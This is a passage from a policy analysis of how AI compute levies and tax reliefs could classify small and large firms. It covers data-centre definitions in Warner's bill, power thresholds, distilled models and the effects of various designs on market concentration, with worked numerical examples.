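An exemption for small operators does little for a start-up that rents all its computing from a large supplier. Congress could instead let small customers buy computing tax-free. A start-up with a $4 million cloud bill would give its supplier a certificate, and the supplier would leave that $4 million out of its taxable receipts. Congress would have to cap these purchases, for example at $10 million a year for each corporate group, or start-ups could resell tax-free computing to larger firms. The supplier might also keep part of the saving, though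 this would be harder if it had to show the levy separately on each bill.

Universities are hard to classify because the August paper does not mention them or non-profit laboratories. The exclusion for IT departments may not cover a university's computers, since students are not part of its workforce. A university would owe little under a receipts tax unless it sold computing to outside companies, but under a 2% hardware levy it would owe $1 million a year on $50 million of chips, even if it used them only for research.

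Exempting every non-profit would be too broad. A company could give chips to a university in return for most of the computing time, and a non-profit can control a commercial developer, as the OpenAI Foundation did after OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. US tax law makes charities pay income tax on profits from businesses unrelated to their charitable purpose. A levy could apply the same principle by taxing a university only on the share of computing time that companies use.

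### Warner's definition of an AI data centre

Senator Warner introduced his bill, S. 5054, on 21 July 2026, according to the U.S. Senate record. The bill would withdraw bonus depreciation from any "AI data center", which it defines by use instead of size. The site must be a permanent or semi-permanent structure, or a group of them, dedicated to computing and network equipment and to storing, processing and moving data. It must contain at least one graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI, and at least 20% of it must be "used for developing or operating artificial intelligence".

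Lautz and colleagues object that the bill does not say how to measure the 20% limit. The literal wording is 20% of the structure, which suggests floor space. But AI servers use far more power than ordinary ones, so a data centre could have AI equipment on 10% of its floor and still use half of its electricity for AI. It would keep the tax break if officials measured floor space but lose it if they measured electricity.

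The uncertainty is large enough to affect the revenue estimates. Lautz and colleagues assume that 35% of data centres pass the 20% test in their low scenario, 50% in their central one and 70% in their high one. Together with different assumptions about the green-building exception, these shares imply that the bill could affect between $37.9 billion and $101.1 billion of investment in 2027.

Deciding which work counts as AI is also hard. The bill borrows its definition of AI from a 2020 law. That definition covers systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, so a bank's fraud detection could count. Faivre and Cen ask whether officials should count the electricity used to produce search results, which indirectly produce data for training AI models. A neocloud may not know whether its customers use the chips they rent to train a model or to make a film.

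Companies with many sites could avoid the test most easily, as with a power limit for each site. A cloud company with ten equal sites could devote 19% of each to AI, almost two full sites' worth, and keep bonus depreciation at all ten. Officials could instead measure the share of a site's electricity that goes to AI chips and withdraw the same share of the tax break. A site that used 19% of its electricity for AI would then lose 19% of its bonus depreciation, and one that used 21% would lose only slightly more.

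The GPU condition could also favour hyperscalers that design their own chips. The U.S. Senate text describes a GPU as a circuit that accelerates image rendering as well as graphics and parallel computation. Google designs its AI chips for machine learning, not for rendering images, so a data centre with only those chips might fall outside the definition. The company would have to keep every GPU out of the building, however, because a single one would meet the condition.

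### Power limits

The tax part of Warner's bill has no minimum size. At the earlier estimate of $29 million per $1 billion of chips, a profitable company with $20 million of chips at a small site would lose about $580,000 from the delay in its deductions. The bill's 25-megawatt threshold applies only to its disclosure rules. Operators of data centres at or above the threshold would have to report their water use, electricity use and backup power every year. Their first report would be due 180 days before a new site opened, or within 180 days of the bill becoming law for an existing site.

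The penalties for missing these reports do not depend on the operator's size. An operator could owe up to $50,000 a day for negligence and up to $100,000 a day for knowingly failing to report. Negligently filing a report 30 days late could therefore cost $1.5 million, which is trivial for a hyperscaler but could be a whole year's profit for the owner of a single site.

Other measures set very different power limits, and Florida's favours large sites instead of small ones. Greenberg Traurig's *Florida Legislature Passes Bill to End Sales Tax Exemption* describes a 2025 bill that ends a sales tax exemption for data centres below 100 megawatts but keeps it for the largest sites. The law firm warns that some customers of smaller sites might use the loss of the exemption to end or renegotiate their leases.

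The table shows how these measures would treat an AI data centre of 22 megawatts whose owner has no other sites.

| Measure | Size test | Effect on the 22-megawatt site | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salinas bill | Over 1 megawatt | Pays the electricity tax | Leddy |
| Senate energy bill | 20 megawatts or more | Pays more of its grid costs | Legal 500 |
| Warner bill, tax part | No minimum | Loses bonus depreciation, unless it has a strong green-building rating | U.S. Senate |
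| Warner bill, disclosure part | 25 megawatts or more | Does not have to report | U.S. Senate |
| Wyden draft, rule on private REITs | 25 megawatts or more | A private REIT could still buy it and keep its tax treatment | Cato Institute |
| McDonald Rivet bill | Over 50 megawatts | Keeps its federal tax breaks | Akin |
| Florida bill | Under 100 megawatts | Loses its sales tax exemption | Greenberg Traurig |

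A power limit is easy to check, but it applies to a site instead of a firm. It also becomes more generous as chips improve, because newer chips can do more computing with the same power.

### Companies that a hyperscaler partly owns

The Senate energy bill adds together sites under common ownership or control, so a company with three 8-megawatt sites would reach the bill's 20-megawatt limit. Rules like this count affiliates together, meaning companies that control one another or share a controlling owner. The bill also counts a project's later phases if the company can reasonably expect the full project to reach 20 megawatts.

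Since January 2026, California's AI safety law, SB 53, has placed its strictest duties on developers of the most compute-intensive models if they and their affiliates together have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. US tax law similarly combines companies' revenue, generally when one owns more than half of another, to decide which businesses are small enough to use simpler accounting methods.

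A majority-ownership test can miss a company that depends heavily on a hyperscaler. Suppose a hyperscaler owns 30% of a developer with $150 million of receipts, supplies all its chips and can veto its sale. If the levy exempts the first $200 million of receipts, the developer pays nothing. Lowering the ownership threshold to 25% would make the developer an affiliate of the hyperscaler. The two would then share one exemption, which the hyperscaler has already used up, so the developer would owe $4.5 million under a 3% levy. Hyperscalers would have a reason to keep their stakes just below 25%, which could leave challengers short of money.

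A gradual rule would reduce a firm's allowance by the percentage of its shares that hyperscalers own. If a hyperscaler owned 30% of the developer's shares, the developer's allowance would be $140 million and it would owe $300,000. Each further percentage point would cost it at most $60,000 a year, so the levy would rarely be the reason it turned down an investment.

A company can control another firm without owning it. Lautz and colleagues worry that the August paper's rule on loans and guarantees, part of its deemed-receipts system, could cover anyone with a complex financial arrangement. The staff limit the rule to the largest companies, but officials would still have to judge when one of these companies effectively controlled another firm.

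A vague test of control can also hurt start-ups with no link to a hyperscaler. The US Small Business Administration can treat an investor as controlling a company if the investor can veto its ordinary decisions. When the agency began offering emergency loans in 2020, many start-ups feared that it would count their staff with that of every other company their investors backed. An AI levy could avoid this by ignoring venture capital funds and listing the rights that count as control, such as the power to set a developer's prices. Hyperscalers should also have to report their stakes, because a start-up may not know who owns each of its shareholders.

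### Fine-tuned models

A size test based on training compute needs a rule for which firm is charged for operations that another company performed. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in 2024 for others to download and modify. Suppose a start-up fine-tunes that model with another 10²² operations. If the levy counts all the training behind the finished model, the start-up is charged for almost 4,000 times as many operations as it performed. At 5 cents per 10¹⁸ operations, it would owe $1.9 million instead of $500, and the government would tax Meta's training again each time another company modified the model.

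The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a model generally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification used more than a third as much computing as the original training. For the Llama model, that limit is about 1.27 × 10²⁵ operations, and the start-up used far less.

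The one-third rule can be too lenient with large companies. A firm could spend 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations on modifying the Llama model, more than the AI Act's threshold for a new model, and still fall below one third. The Commission calls the fraction indicative, so it could make an exception. SB 53 uses a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. It applies only to a developer that has itself used, or plans to use, that much computing, so it would not cover a start-up that made a small change to somebody else's model.

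For a levy, the simplest solution is to charge each company for the operations it performs. This avoids double taxation and doesn't require a special fraction for modifications.

### Distilled models

Distillation trains a smaller model (the student) on the outputs of a more capable one (the teacher). The student can then perform well on many tasks even though its developer used far less computing. Training takes roughly 6 operations per parameter for each token in the training data, and generating text takes about 2 per parameter for each token generated.

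Suppose a teacher model has 200 billion parameters and was trained on 30 trillion tokens. A student model with 30 billion parameters is trained on 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text, then on 100 billion tokens that the teacher generates. The student's size under the levy depends on what officials count.

| What officials count | Operations |
|---|---|
| The student's own training | 2.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Also the operations the teacher used to write its examples | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
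| Also the teacher's own training | 3.9 × 10²⁵ |

The AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but this adds little to the student model's total, which stays well below 10²⁵ FLOP. Counting the compute used to train the teacher model would put the student above the threshold. But the same rule would attribute all of that compute to a start-up that used only a few hundred of the teacher's answers.

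In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek showed how well distillation can work by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems with solutions generated by its larger R1 model. The smaller model scored 72.6% on a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, compared with 63.6% for OpenAI's o1-mini. By the same rough formula, training the smaller model before fine-tuning took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, around a third of the EU threshold.

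A levy on training compute would be much lower for a distilled model than for the model whose outputs it was trained on. This helps challengers catch up, but it may help incumbents more, because they can distil their own models freely, while many AI companies forbid customers from using their models' outputs to train competing ones.

A capability test would treat the distilled model as large, but the firm that built it could still be a start-up with almost no sales. The EU's AI Act partly addresses the gap between computing and capability by letting the Commission designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, using evidence such as benchmark results and the number of users. An AI safety bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 instead covered a model distilled from one of the largest models if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing, which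 would have left out most start-ups.

A capability levy probably works best with separate tests for the model and the firm. Officials could set the rate by the model's capability and exempt developers whose corporate groups have low revenue. A start-up with an excellent distilled model would then pay nothing until it had customers.

### What each mistake costs

The next table compares what small firms would pay under a rule that misclassifies them and under a better one. The figures are based on an assumed 3% receipts tax for the operator, the start-up and the partly owned developer, a 2% hardware levy for the insurer and the university, and a charge of 5 cents per 10¹⁸ operations for the fine-tuner.

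| Small firm wrongly charged | Rule that causes the error | Cost | Better rule | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator with $20 million of receipts, $2 million from a hyperscaler | Any sale to a hyperscaler ends the exemption | $600,000 | Tax only the hyperscaler's payments | $60,000 |
| Insurer with $20 million of servers, 5% for outside customers | Any sale of AI ends the exclusion | $400,000 | Tax only the outside share | $20,000 |
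| University with $50 million of chips, 10% for companies | No exclusion for research | $1 million | Tax only the companies' share | $100,000 |
| Start-up with a $4 million cloud bill | Only operators can be exempt | $124,000, if the supplier passes on the full tax | Tax-free purchases for small customers | Nothing |
| Developer with $150 million of receipts, 30% hyperscaler-owned | A 25% stake makes it an affiliate | $4.5 million | Reduce its allowance by 30% | $300,000 |
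| Start-up that fine-tunes an open model | Count the original training too | $1.9 million | Count only its own operations | $500 |

Large firms can count as small for many of the same reasons. A revenue test, for example, would classify a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell as small. Investors valued one such company, Safe Superintelligence, at $32 billion in April 2025.

| Large firm wrongly spared | Test that misses it | Better rule |
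|---|---|---|
| Developer that rents $2 billion of computing a year | Value of the hardware it owns | Count rented computing as well |
| Laboratory worth $32 billion with no product | Revenue | Add a second test based on yearly spending on computing |
| Company with five 24-megawatt data centres | 25 megawatts at each site | Add up sites under common control |
| Cloud company that uses 19% of every site for AI | 20% AI use at each site | Tax each site's AI share |
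| Company with most of the computing time on a university's chips | Exemption for non-profits | Tax according to who uses the chips |
| Profitable developer that sells a distilled model | Training compute | Test the revenue of the whole group |

Exempting a laboratory that has no product may be reasonable if the levy is meant to share the gains from AI, but not if it is meant to pay for strain on the electricity grid.

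### Rulings and appeals

Better rules usually require more evidence, which can be expensive for a small firm. A company can reduce the uncertainty by seeking an advance ruling, in which the tax agency says how it will apply the law before the company acts. Before signing the contract, the operator with the $2 million offer could ask the agency whether the customer counts as a hyperscaler.

The IRS already gives such rulings, but its standard fee was $38,000 in 2024, with lower fees for applicants that earned less than $1 million. If an adviser charged another $30,000, the operator would spend $68,000 to settle whether it owed $600,000. That is probably worthwhile, but an operator with $2 million of receipts would spend more on the ruling than the $60,000 a year it might owe. The IRS also generally declines to rule on questions that depend mainly on facts, so it might explain how to measure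 the 20% AI share in Warner's bill without saying whether a particular data centre was above it.

The government could make rulings free for firms below a certain revenue and publish them without the firms' names, so that others could rely on them. It could also create a safe harbour, a set of simple conditions that guarantee a firm the exemption. For example, a group with less than $50 million of receipts and no customer certified as a hyperscaler could count as small after filing a one-page declaration. Only firms near the limit or with unusual owners would then need a ruling.

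Appeals can also be harder on small firms. For most federal excise taxes, a company has to pay before it can challenge the bill in court. Suppose the operator pays $600,000 and wins it back after two years with 6% interest. If its investors expect a 15% return, the wait costs it about $119,000 even after the interest. An incumbent whose investors expect 8% would lose about $26,000 on the same claim. Both would need lawyers, but the incumbent may already employ some.

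Congress could let small firms delay payment of a disputed levy until the appeal ended and charge them interest if they lost. Some would appeal just to borrow from the government, but an interest rate close to what a bank would charge them would discourage this.

Appeals over a model's size could be partly based on the AI Act's procedure. A developer whose model passes 10²⁵ training operations must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can argue at the same time that the model does not pose the risks the threshold is meant to catch. If the Commission designates a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, the developer can ask for a new assessment after six months. A start-up might struggle to produce the technical evidence for such an argument, so a levy that used this procedure would work better if officials ran the tests themselves.

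## Estimating the effect on market concentration

Relief can lower one firm's bill and raise another's without moving any customers between them. To find out whether it would change market shares, an analyst could work through five steps:

1. Define the market. It could be AI chips, cloud computing, frontier models (the most capable ones) or the services that companies build on them.
2. Record what each firm bought before and after any cut-off date, what it rents and what it earns.
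3. Calculate each firm's effective rate under each relief.
4. Adjust the headline rate until every design raises the same revenue.
5. Estimate how prices, investment, entry and exit would differ from what would happen without the levy.

The fourth step is easy to forget, but without it the estimate leaves out the need to replace the lost revenue, so every relief looks harmless to the firms that don't get it.

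### Defining and measuring the market

Competition authorities often define a market by asking whether a single company that controlled all of it could profitably raise prices by about 5%. If too many customers would switch to something else, the authorities widen the definition to include it. Neoclouds and hyperscalers both belong in the cloud market because a start-up can move from one to the other fairly easily. AI chips are a separate market, since a start-up can't train a large model on ordinary processors.

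Estimated concentration also depends on how computing capacity is measured. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on Epoch AI's estimates, gives two measures of the AI chips sold up to mid-2026. The first is peak computing power. The second is capacity for agentic inference, which means running models that carry out long tasks, and it also accounts for memory and the speed of the connections between chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up 50% of the total on the first measure and about 73% on the second. Blackwell's share alone gives an HHI of at least 2,500 on the first measure and 5,300 on the second, before counting Nvidia's older chips. Neither measure is exact. When Epoch AI tested one of the newest chips on a real model, the chip ran at about half the calculated speed.

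Ownership of the chips is much less concentrated than their manufacture. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It estimates that Google had the most, with the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100s, or roughly 25% of the total, followed by Microsoft with just under 3.5 million, Amazon with 2.5 million, Meta with 2.25 million and Oracle with a little over 1 million. If no other owner is larger than Oracle, the HHI for ownership is between about 1,240 and 1,380.

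For cloud computing, the best recent figures come from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon had 26% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Including the smaller companies, the HHI is about 1,360. Rounding could move this by a few dozen points either way.

| Market | Measure | Approximate HHI |
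|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Share of agentic inference capacity, mid-2026 | At least 5,300 |
| AI chips | Share of peak computing power, mid-2026 | At least 2,500 |
| Ownership of AI chips | Share of peak computing power, end of 2025 | 1,240 to 1,380 |
| Cloud infrastructure | Share of spending, third quarter of 2026 | 1,360 |
| Frontier models | Five developers, if they were the whole market | At least 2,000 |

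Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800. By that standard, the chip market is highly concentrated, but the cloud market is not.

The last row of the table follows from arithmetic alone, since five firms cannot have an HHI below 2,000. Epoch AI estimates how much computing OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI each use, but computing use is a poor guide to sales, because a developer may use most of its chips for research or give its model away inside another product. AI services are even harder to measure, because nearly any software company might now sell one.

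A levy in one country also requires national figures, and most of the figures above are global. The cloud figures are also too broad, because AI accounts for only about a third of cloud spending, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Officials could not calculate tax bills directly from the ownership estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* advises against using them to value companies' assets, partly because outside investors own some of the chips it attributes to technology companies.

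Industry studies tend to describe the market differently. Copenhagen Economics' *Compute for Gen AI*, which draws on research from April to June 2025, argues that suppliers of AI computing face growing competition. It names no commissioning party, but its file name refers to AWS, Amazon's cloud business. As evidence, it cites a count of more than 100 suppliers, the rapid growth of newer ones and a fall in the price of computing. The number of suppliers is a poor measure of concentration, though, because the three largest cloud companies can have 61% of spending however many small ones share the rest. The fall in price could come from better chips rather than stronger competition between the companies that rent them out.

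### What is already changing without a levy

Concentration changes a good deal from year to year, so simply comparing the HHI before and after a levy would be misleading. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon had 29% of the cloud market, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. The five largest companies contributed about 1,435 points to the HHI then and 1,325 a year later, mostly because Google gained on Amazon, not because small firms gained share. Over a slightly earlier period, the five largest owners of AI chips increased their combined share. An analyst could therefore conclude that a levy lowered concentration or raised it, depending on whether they looked only at the cloud market or only at chip ownership.

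Newer companies are gaining some market share too. SpaceX, which bought xAI, started selling cloud services in 2026 and already has about 3% of the market. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, told Haranas that many of the newcomers will struggle to make a profit and that he expects consolidation. So some would probably close or merge even if Congress did nothing.

The developers may also stop relying solely on rented computing. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) describes them as becoming hyperscalers themselves. Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will control most of the world's usable AI computing by 2028, according to Wallstreetcn's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. That forecast depends on both companies raising enormous sums, and "control" may include computing they rent. But if it is even partly right,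 a levy's effect on market shares would be hard to detect among much larger changes.

The best evidence would come from comparing similar firms that do and don't face a levy. Once Alberta's levy has run for a few years, for example, researchers could compare data centres just above and just below 75 megawatts, or compare construction in Alberta with construction in neighbouring provinces. But there may be too few data centres for a reliable result, and a single large project could reverse it.

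### Four firms under a 2% levy

Until then, a hypothetical example can at least show whether each relief raises or lowers concentration. Suppose four firms own all the AI computing hardware in a country, and each dollar spent on hardware buys the same amount of computing power. The government charges an annual levy of 2% of the hardware's original cost.

| Firm | Bought before the cut-off | Bought since | Share of computing | Levy with no relief |
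|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 billion | $300 billion | 57.1% | $8.0 billion |
| B | $50 billion | $150 billion | 28.6% | $4.0 billion |
| C | $5 billion | $75 billion | 11.4% | $1.6 billion |
| D | None | $20 billion | 2.9% | $0.4 billion |

The HHI is about 4,220 and the levy raises $14.0 billion. The next table gives each firm's effective rate if the government adds one relief and keeps the headline rate at 2%. The rates for the income-tax credit assume that only A and B are profitable and that the credit is non-refundable.

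| Relief | A | B | C | D | Net revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | $14.0 billion |
| Exempt old assets | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.875% | 2% | $10.9 billion |
| Exempt old assets, except A's | 2% | 1.5% | 1.875% | 2% | $12.9 billion |
| Income-tax credit | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% | $2.0 billion |
| Allowance of $50 billion each | 1.75% | 1.5% | 0.75% | 0% | $10.6 billion |

A is twice as large as B, but both gain equally from the exemption for old assets relative to their size, because a quarter of each firm's hardware is old. Denying the exemption to A leaves B with the lowest rate. D gains nothing from this change unless A's higher bill makes A a weaker competitor.

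The gap between old and new assets would not last long. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, assets bought before a cut-off date would fall to a quarter of total capacity in about 14 months. By the end of 2026, assets from before 2024 would make up about 3% of total capacity, or about 8% of total cost if computing became 30% cheaper each year. Old buildings would keep their share for longer than old chips.

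### Holding revenue constant

If the government still needs $14.0 billion, it has to raise the headline rate. When it exempts old assets, only $545 billion of the $700 billion remains taxable, so the rate must rise to

14.0 / 545 = 2.57%

D's bill then rises from $0.40 billion to $0.51 billion, even though nothing about D has changed. C's bill rises from $1.60 billion to $1.93 billion, while A and B pay less than they would with no relief.

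With the income-tax credit, the levy cannot meet the revenue target at any sensible rate. A and B get back whatever they pay, so C and D would have to provide all $14.0 billion, which would require a rate of 14%. In practice, the government would accept less revenue or limit the credit.

The table below covers the other designs. Its last column is a rough projection, not a forecast. It assumes that a firm paying less than it would under a plain 2% levy spends the savings on extra hardware, that a firm paying more buys less hardware, and that nothing else changes for five years.

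| Design that raises $14.0 billion | Headline rate | A | B | C | D | HHI after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relief | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 4,220 |
| Exempt old assets | 2.57% | 1.93% | 1.93% | 2.41% | 2.57% | 4,245 |
| Exempt old assets, except A's | 2.17% | 2.17% | 1.63% | 2.03% | 2.17% | 4,195 |
| Allowance of $50 billion each | 2.64% | 2.31% | 1.98% | 0.99% | 0% | 4,136 |

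When only A loses the exemption, the HHI falls slightly because B gains on A. But D pays a higher effective rate than under the plain levy, and its share shrinks. Someone who cares about entry should therefore look at D's share as well as the HHI.

### Why unequal rates may leave market shares unchanged

Like a credit for early chip purchases, the exemption for old assets gives A more cash but does not make its growth cheaper, because all four firms pay the same 2.57% on their next chip. The income-tax credit does make growth cheaper for A and B, which pay nothing extra on their next chip as long as they owe enough income tax to use the credit. An allowance instead favors D, which could add another $30 billion of hardware tax-free, while A would pay 2.64% on everything it added.

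Whether extra cash leads to extra computing depends on how easily a firm can borrow. If A can already finance every project it considers worthwhile, it may give the money to shareholders, and the projection above overstates the effect. But if lenders advance $3 for every $1 of a firm's own money, each dollar of levy can reduce its hardware spending by $4. If this were true of all four firms, exempting old assets would change the HHI by about four times as much, or nearly 100 points. The merger guidelines treat an increase of more than 100 points from a merger in a highly concentrated market as significant.

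Hyperscalers may no longer be the clearest example of firms with more cash than projects to fund. Amazon reported negative free cash flow of $42.4 billion in October (Parekh, 2026, *‘The Gang’s All Here’ in AI. Amazon, SpaceXSI & Nvidia. ARD #196*), which means its investment exceeded the cash its business brought in. Alphabet and Meta have also had negative free cash flow, according to Al Bayan's *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي*. These companies can still borrow more cheaply than most challengers.

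The levy may also be small compared with other cost differences between these firms. D's $20 billion of hardware is worth an average of about $10 billion over its life. If investors expect a 15% return from D and 8% from A, financing that hardware costs D about $700 million a year more than it would cost A. If A also gets a 10% discount on chips that last five years, it would save a further $400 million a year on the same hardware. Such discounts are plausible because Nvidia depends heavily on a few buyers. Its four or five largest customers have provided about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership estimates.

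By comparison, D would save about $130 million a year if it paid the effective rate that A pays under the exemption for old assets. One good research team could still matter more, because its model might attract more customers than any tax saving could.

### What size of levy would matter

A firm pays a 2% hardware levy every year, so over five years it adds up to 10% of the price of a chip, or about 8% in today's money at an 8% interest rate. For the neocloud with $5 billion of hardware and $2 billion of rent in the earlier example, the annual levy equals 5% of the rent.

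One test is to compare the gap that a relief creates with the gap in finance costs, which is $700 million a year. If old assets are exempt, D's disadvantage is a quarter of the headline rate multiplied by its $20 billion of hardware. This equals the finance gap at a rate of 14% a year, far above any rate in the current proposals. With the income-tax credit, D is at a disadvantage on all of its hardware, so the two gaps are equal at 3.5%. A credit that only profitable firms can use therefore becomes a serious threat to entrants at a lower rate than an exemption for assets that predate a cut-off.

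Exit needs a separate test because it depends on D's whole levy bill, rather than the difference between D and A. If D rents out its computing at the same price as the neocloud, it earns $8 billion a year, with a profit of $800 million at a 10% margin. If prices don't change, a 2% levy takes half of that profit and a 4% levy takes all of it. Exempting old assets while keeping the levy's revenue constant raises the 2% levy's share of D's profit from 50% to 64%. D might then close in a year with low demand.

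D's share contributes only eight points to the HHI, but if D closed, the other firms' shares would rise and the HHI would increase to about 4,460. That increase is much larger than any change in the table, so a levy that causes exits affects concentration more than one that shifts some cash between firms that stay in the market.

Well-funded developers are less exposed to a levy. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If its suppliers passed on a 3% receipts tax in full, Anthropic would pay about $1.2 billion more a year. But its annualized spending, growing 4x a year, rises by that much about every eight days.

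### Raising rivals' costs

The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) how a dominant firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs. If the measure raises its rivals' costs more, they supply less and the market price goes up. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost. It doesn't have to drive anyone out of business or lose money first, as it would in a price war.

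A well-known example is *United Mine Workers v. Pennington*, a 1965 American court case in which small coal producers claimed that large ones had agreed with the union to impose high wages across the industry. The large producers used more machinery, so high wages hurt them less.

Exempting old assets could have a similar effect. Suppose all four firms rent out their computing at the neocloud's price, so that A earns $160 billion a year. At the 2.57% rate, the levy on new hardware equals 6.4% of the rent it brings in. If new hardware sets the market price and the price rises by the full 6.4%, A earns another $10.3 billion and pays a levy of $7.7 billion, which leaves it $2.6 billion better off than with no levy, assuming customers don't buy less. A gains whenever buyers bear more than 75% of the levy on new computing, because 75% of its hardware is taxable.

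If D can pass on its whole bill, it roughly breaks even, and customers pay for A's gain. A's share grows only if D has to cut back or if A uses its extra profit to expand. Still, by this calculation, A has a reason to support a levy that it might be expected to oppose, and to lobby for a cut-off date instead of a lower rate.

### Two views of a levy with small-firm relief

Supporters can argue that such a levy would lower concentration. Faivre and Cen note that governments can design taxes to fall mainly on large companies. With the $50 billion allowance, A's levy on new hardware equals 6.6% of the rent, while D pays nothing. The levy alone means D could charge about 6% less than A on new contracts, a large difference for a company with a 10% margin. The allowance also applies to the purchases D would make to grow. SpaceX's quick arrival in the cloud market suggests that a company with enough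 money can win customers from the leaders, and the allowance would help others do the same.

Opponents can answer that any levy favours the companies most able to absorb it. Google Cloud had an operating margin of 36.2% in the third quarter of 2026, according to IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026). Amazon's cloud business made about $18 billion on $46 billion of revenue, a margin of 39%. If prices stayed the same, a 3% receipts tax would take about 8% of either cloud business's operating profit. It would take 12% of operating profit from the neocloud in the earlier example, or 30% of its profit after interest.

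The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that those companies can afford short-term losses while they wait for AI to become profitable. It also points out that CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, went public with heavy debts and depended on Microsoft for much of its business. A small-firm allowance would not remove that dependence. It also would not help a developer that rents from A, since A would pay the levy and could add it to the rent.

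Among companies that own and rent out chips, an allowance gives smaller firms a cost advantage, so the supporters' argument is stronger there as long as the allowance covers several years of growth. The opponents' argument is stronger for developers. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, some of which also develop competing models. The same levy could therefore make the cloud market less concentrated while making it harder for an independent developer to compete with Google.

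### Taxing rents instead

If the concern is market power, a government could tax its proceeds directly. Economists use "rent" to mean profit beyond what investors need to keep their money in a business. (It has nothing to do with renting chips.) If *π* is a firm's profit, *K* its capital, *r* the normal rate of return and *τ* the tax rate, a rent tax is

*τ* × (*π* − *r* × *K*)

Suppose the normal return is 8% and the four firms earn the profits below.

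| Firm | Capital | Profit | Normal return | Rent | Tax at 38.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $400 billion | $60 billion | $32 billion | $28 billion | $10.9 billion |
| B | $200 billion | $24 billion | $16 billion | $8 billion | $3.1 billion |
| C | $80 billion | $6.4 billion | $6.4 billion | None | None |
| D | $20 billion | $0.8 billion | $1.6 billion | None | None |

This raises the same $14.0 billion without a size limit or a cut-off date. A new chip that earns only the normal return bears no tax, so the tax should discourage less investment than a levy on hardware. The tax also spares D while D earns little, whether D owns or rents its chips.

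The tax would not make A lower its price, though. If A earns $60 billion at one price and $55 billion at a lower one, it keeps more at the higher price under any tax rate below 100%. The government takes part of the gain from A's market power but does not reduce that power. Concentration would fall only if A would otherwise have spent the taxed money on expanding or buying rivals.

Setting the normal return is difficult too. D's investors may want a 15% return because most such companies fail. If D succeeds and earns 15%, a rent tax with an 8% allowance would treat nearly half of its profit as rent. The government could reduce this problem by letting D carry forward the shortfall from its early years with interest. A rent tax also doesn't account for harm to the electricity grid, since an inefficient data centre that earns no rent would pay nothing. Faivre and Cen think such taxes are better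 suited to sharing gains or paying for oversight than to correcting harm.

Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes a simpler version, in which companies with larger profits pay a higher rate. A company with $100 billion of profit might pay over 30%, compared with 20% for a small business. The tax is meant to fall on rents, but the size of a profit is an imperfect sign of them. A company with $1 trillion of capital and an 8% return would earn $80 billion and face a high rate despite having no rent, while a small firm with a local monopoly would pay the low rate.

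Windfall Trust acknowledges that companies would try to split into smaller legal entities, much as Japanese firms did under the value-added tax. It also expects them to move profits to countries with lower rates, so it wants to build on the international agreement that sets a 15% minimum tax for multinationals with at least €750 million of revenue. But that agreement is going ahead without covering American multinationals, which include most of the companies an AI rent tax would target.

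The United States could turn its income tax into something close to a rent tax by ending the deduction for interest and keeping bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the full cost of a chip at once. With that immediate deduction, the government in effect pays a share of the chip's cost and takes the same share of the returns, so the normal return goes untaxed and only the rent is taxed. But companies can also deduct interest, which can subsidize chips bought with borrowed money. Ending the interest deduction would at first hurt neoclouds with large debts the most, while a hyperscaler that paid for its chips with its own cash would lose nothing.
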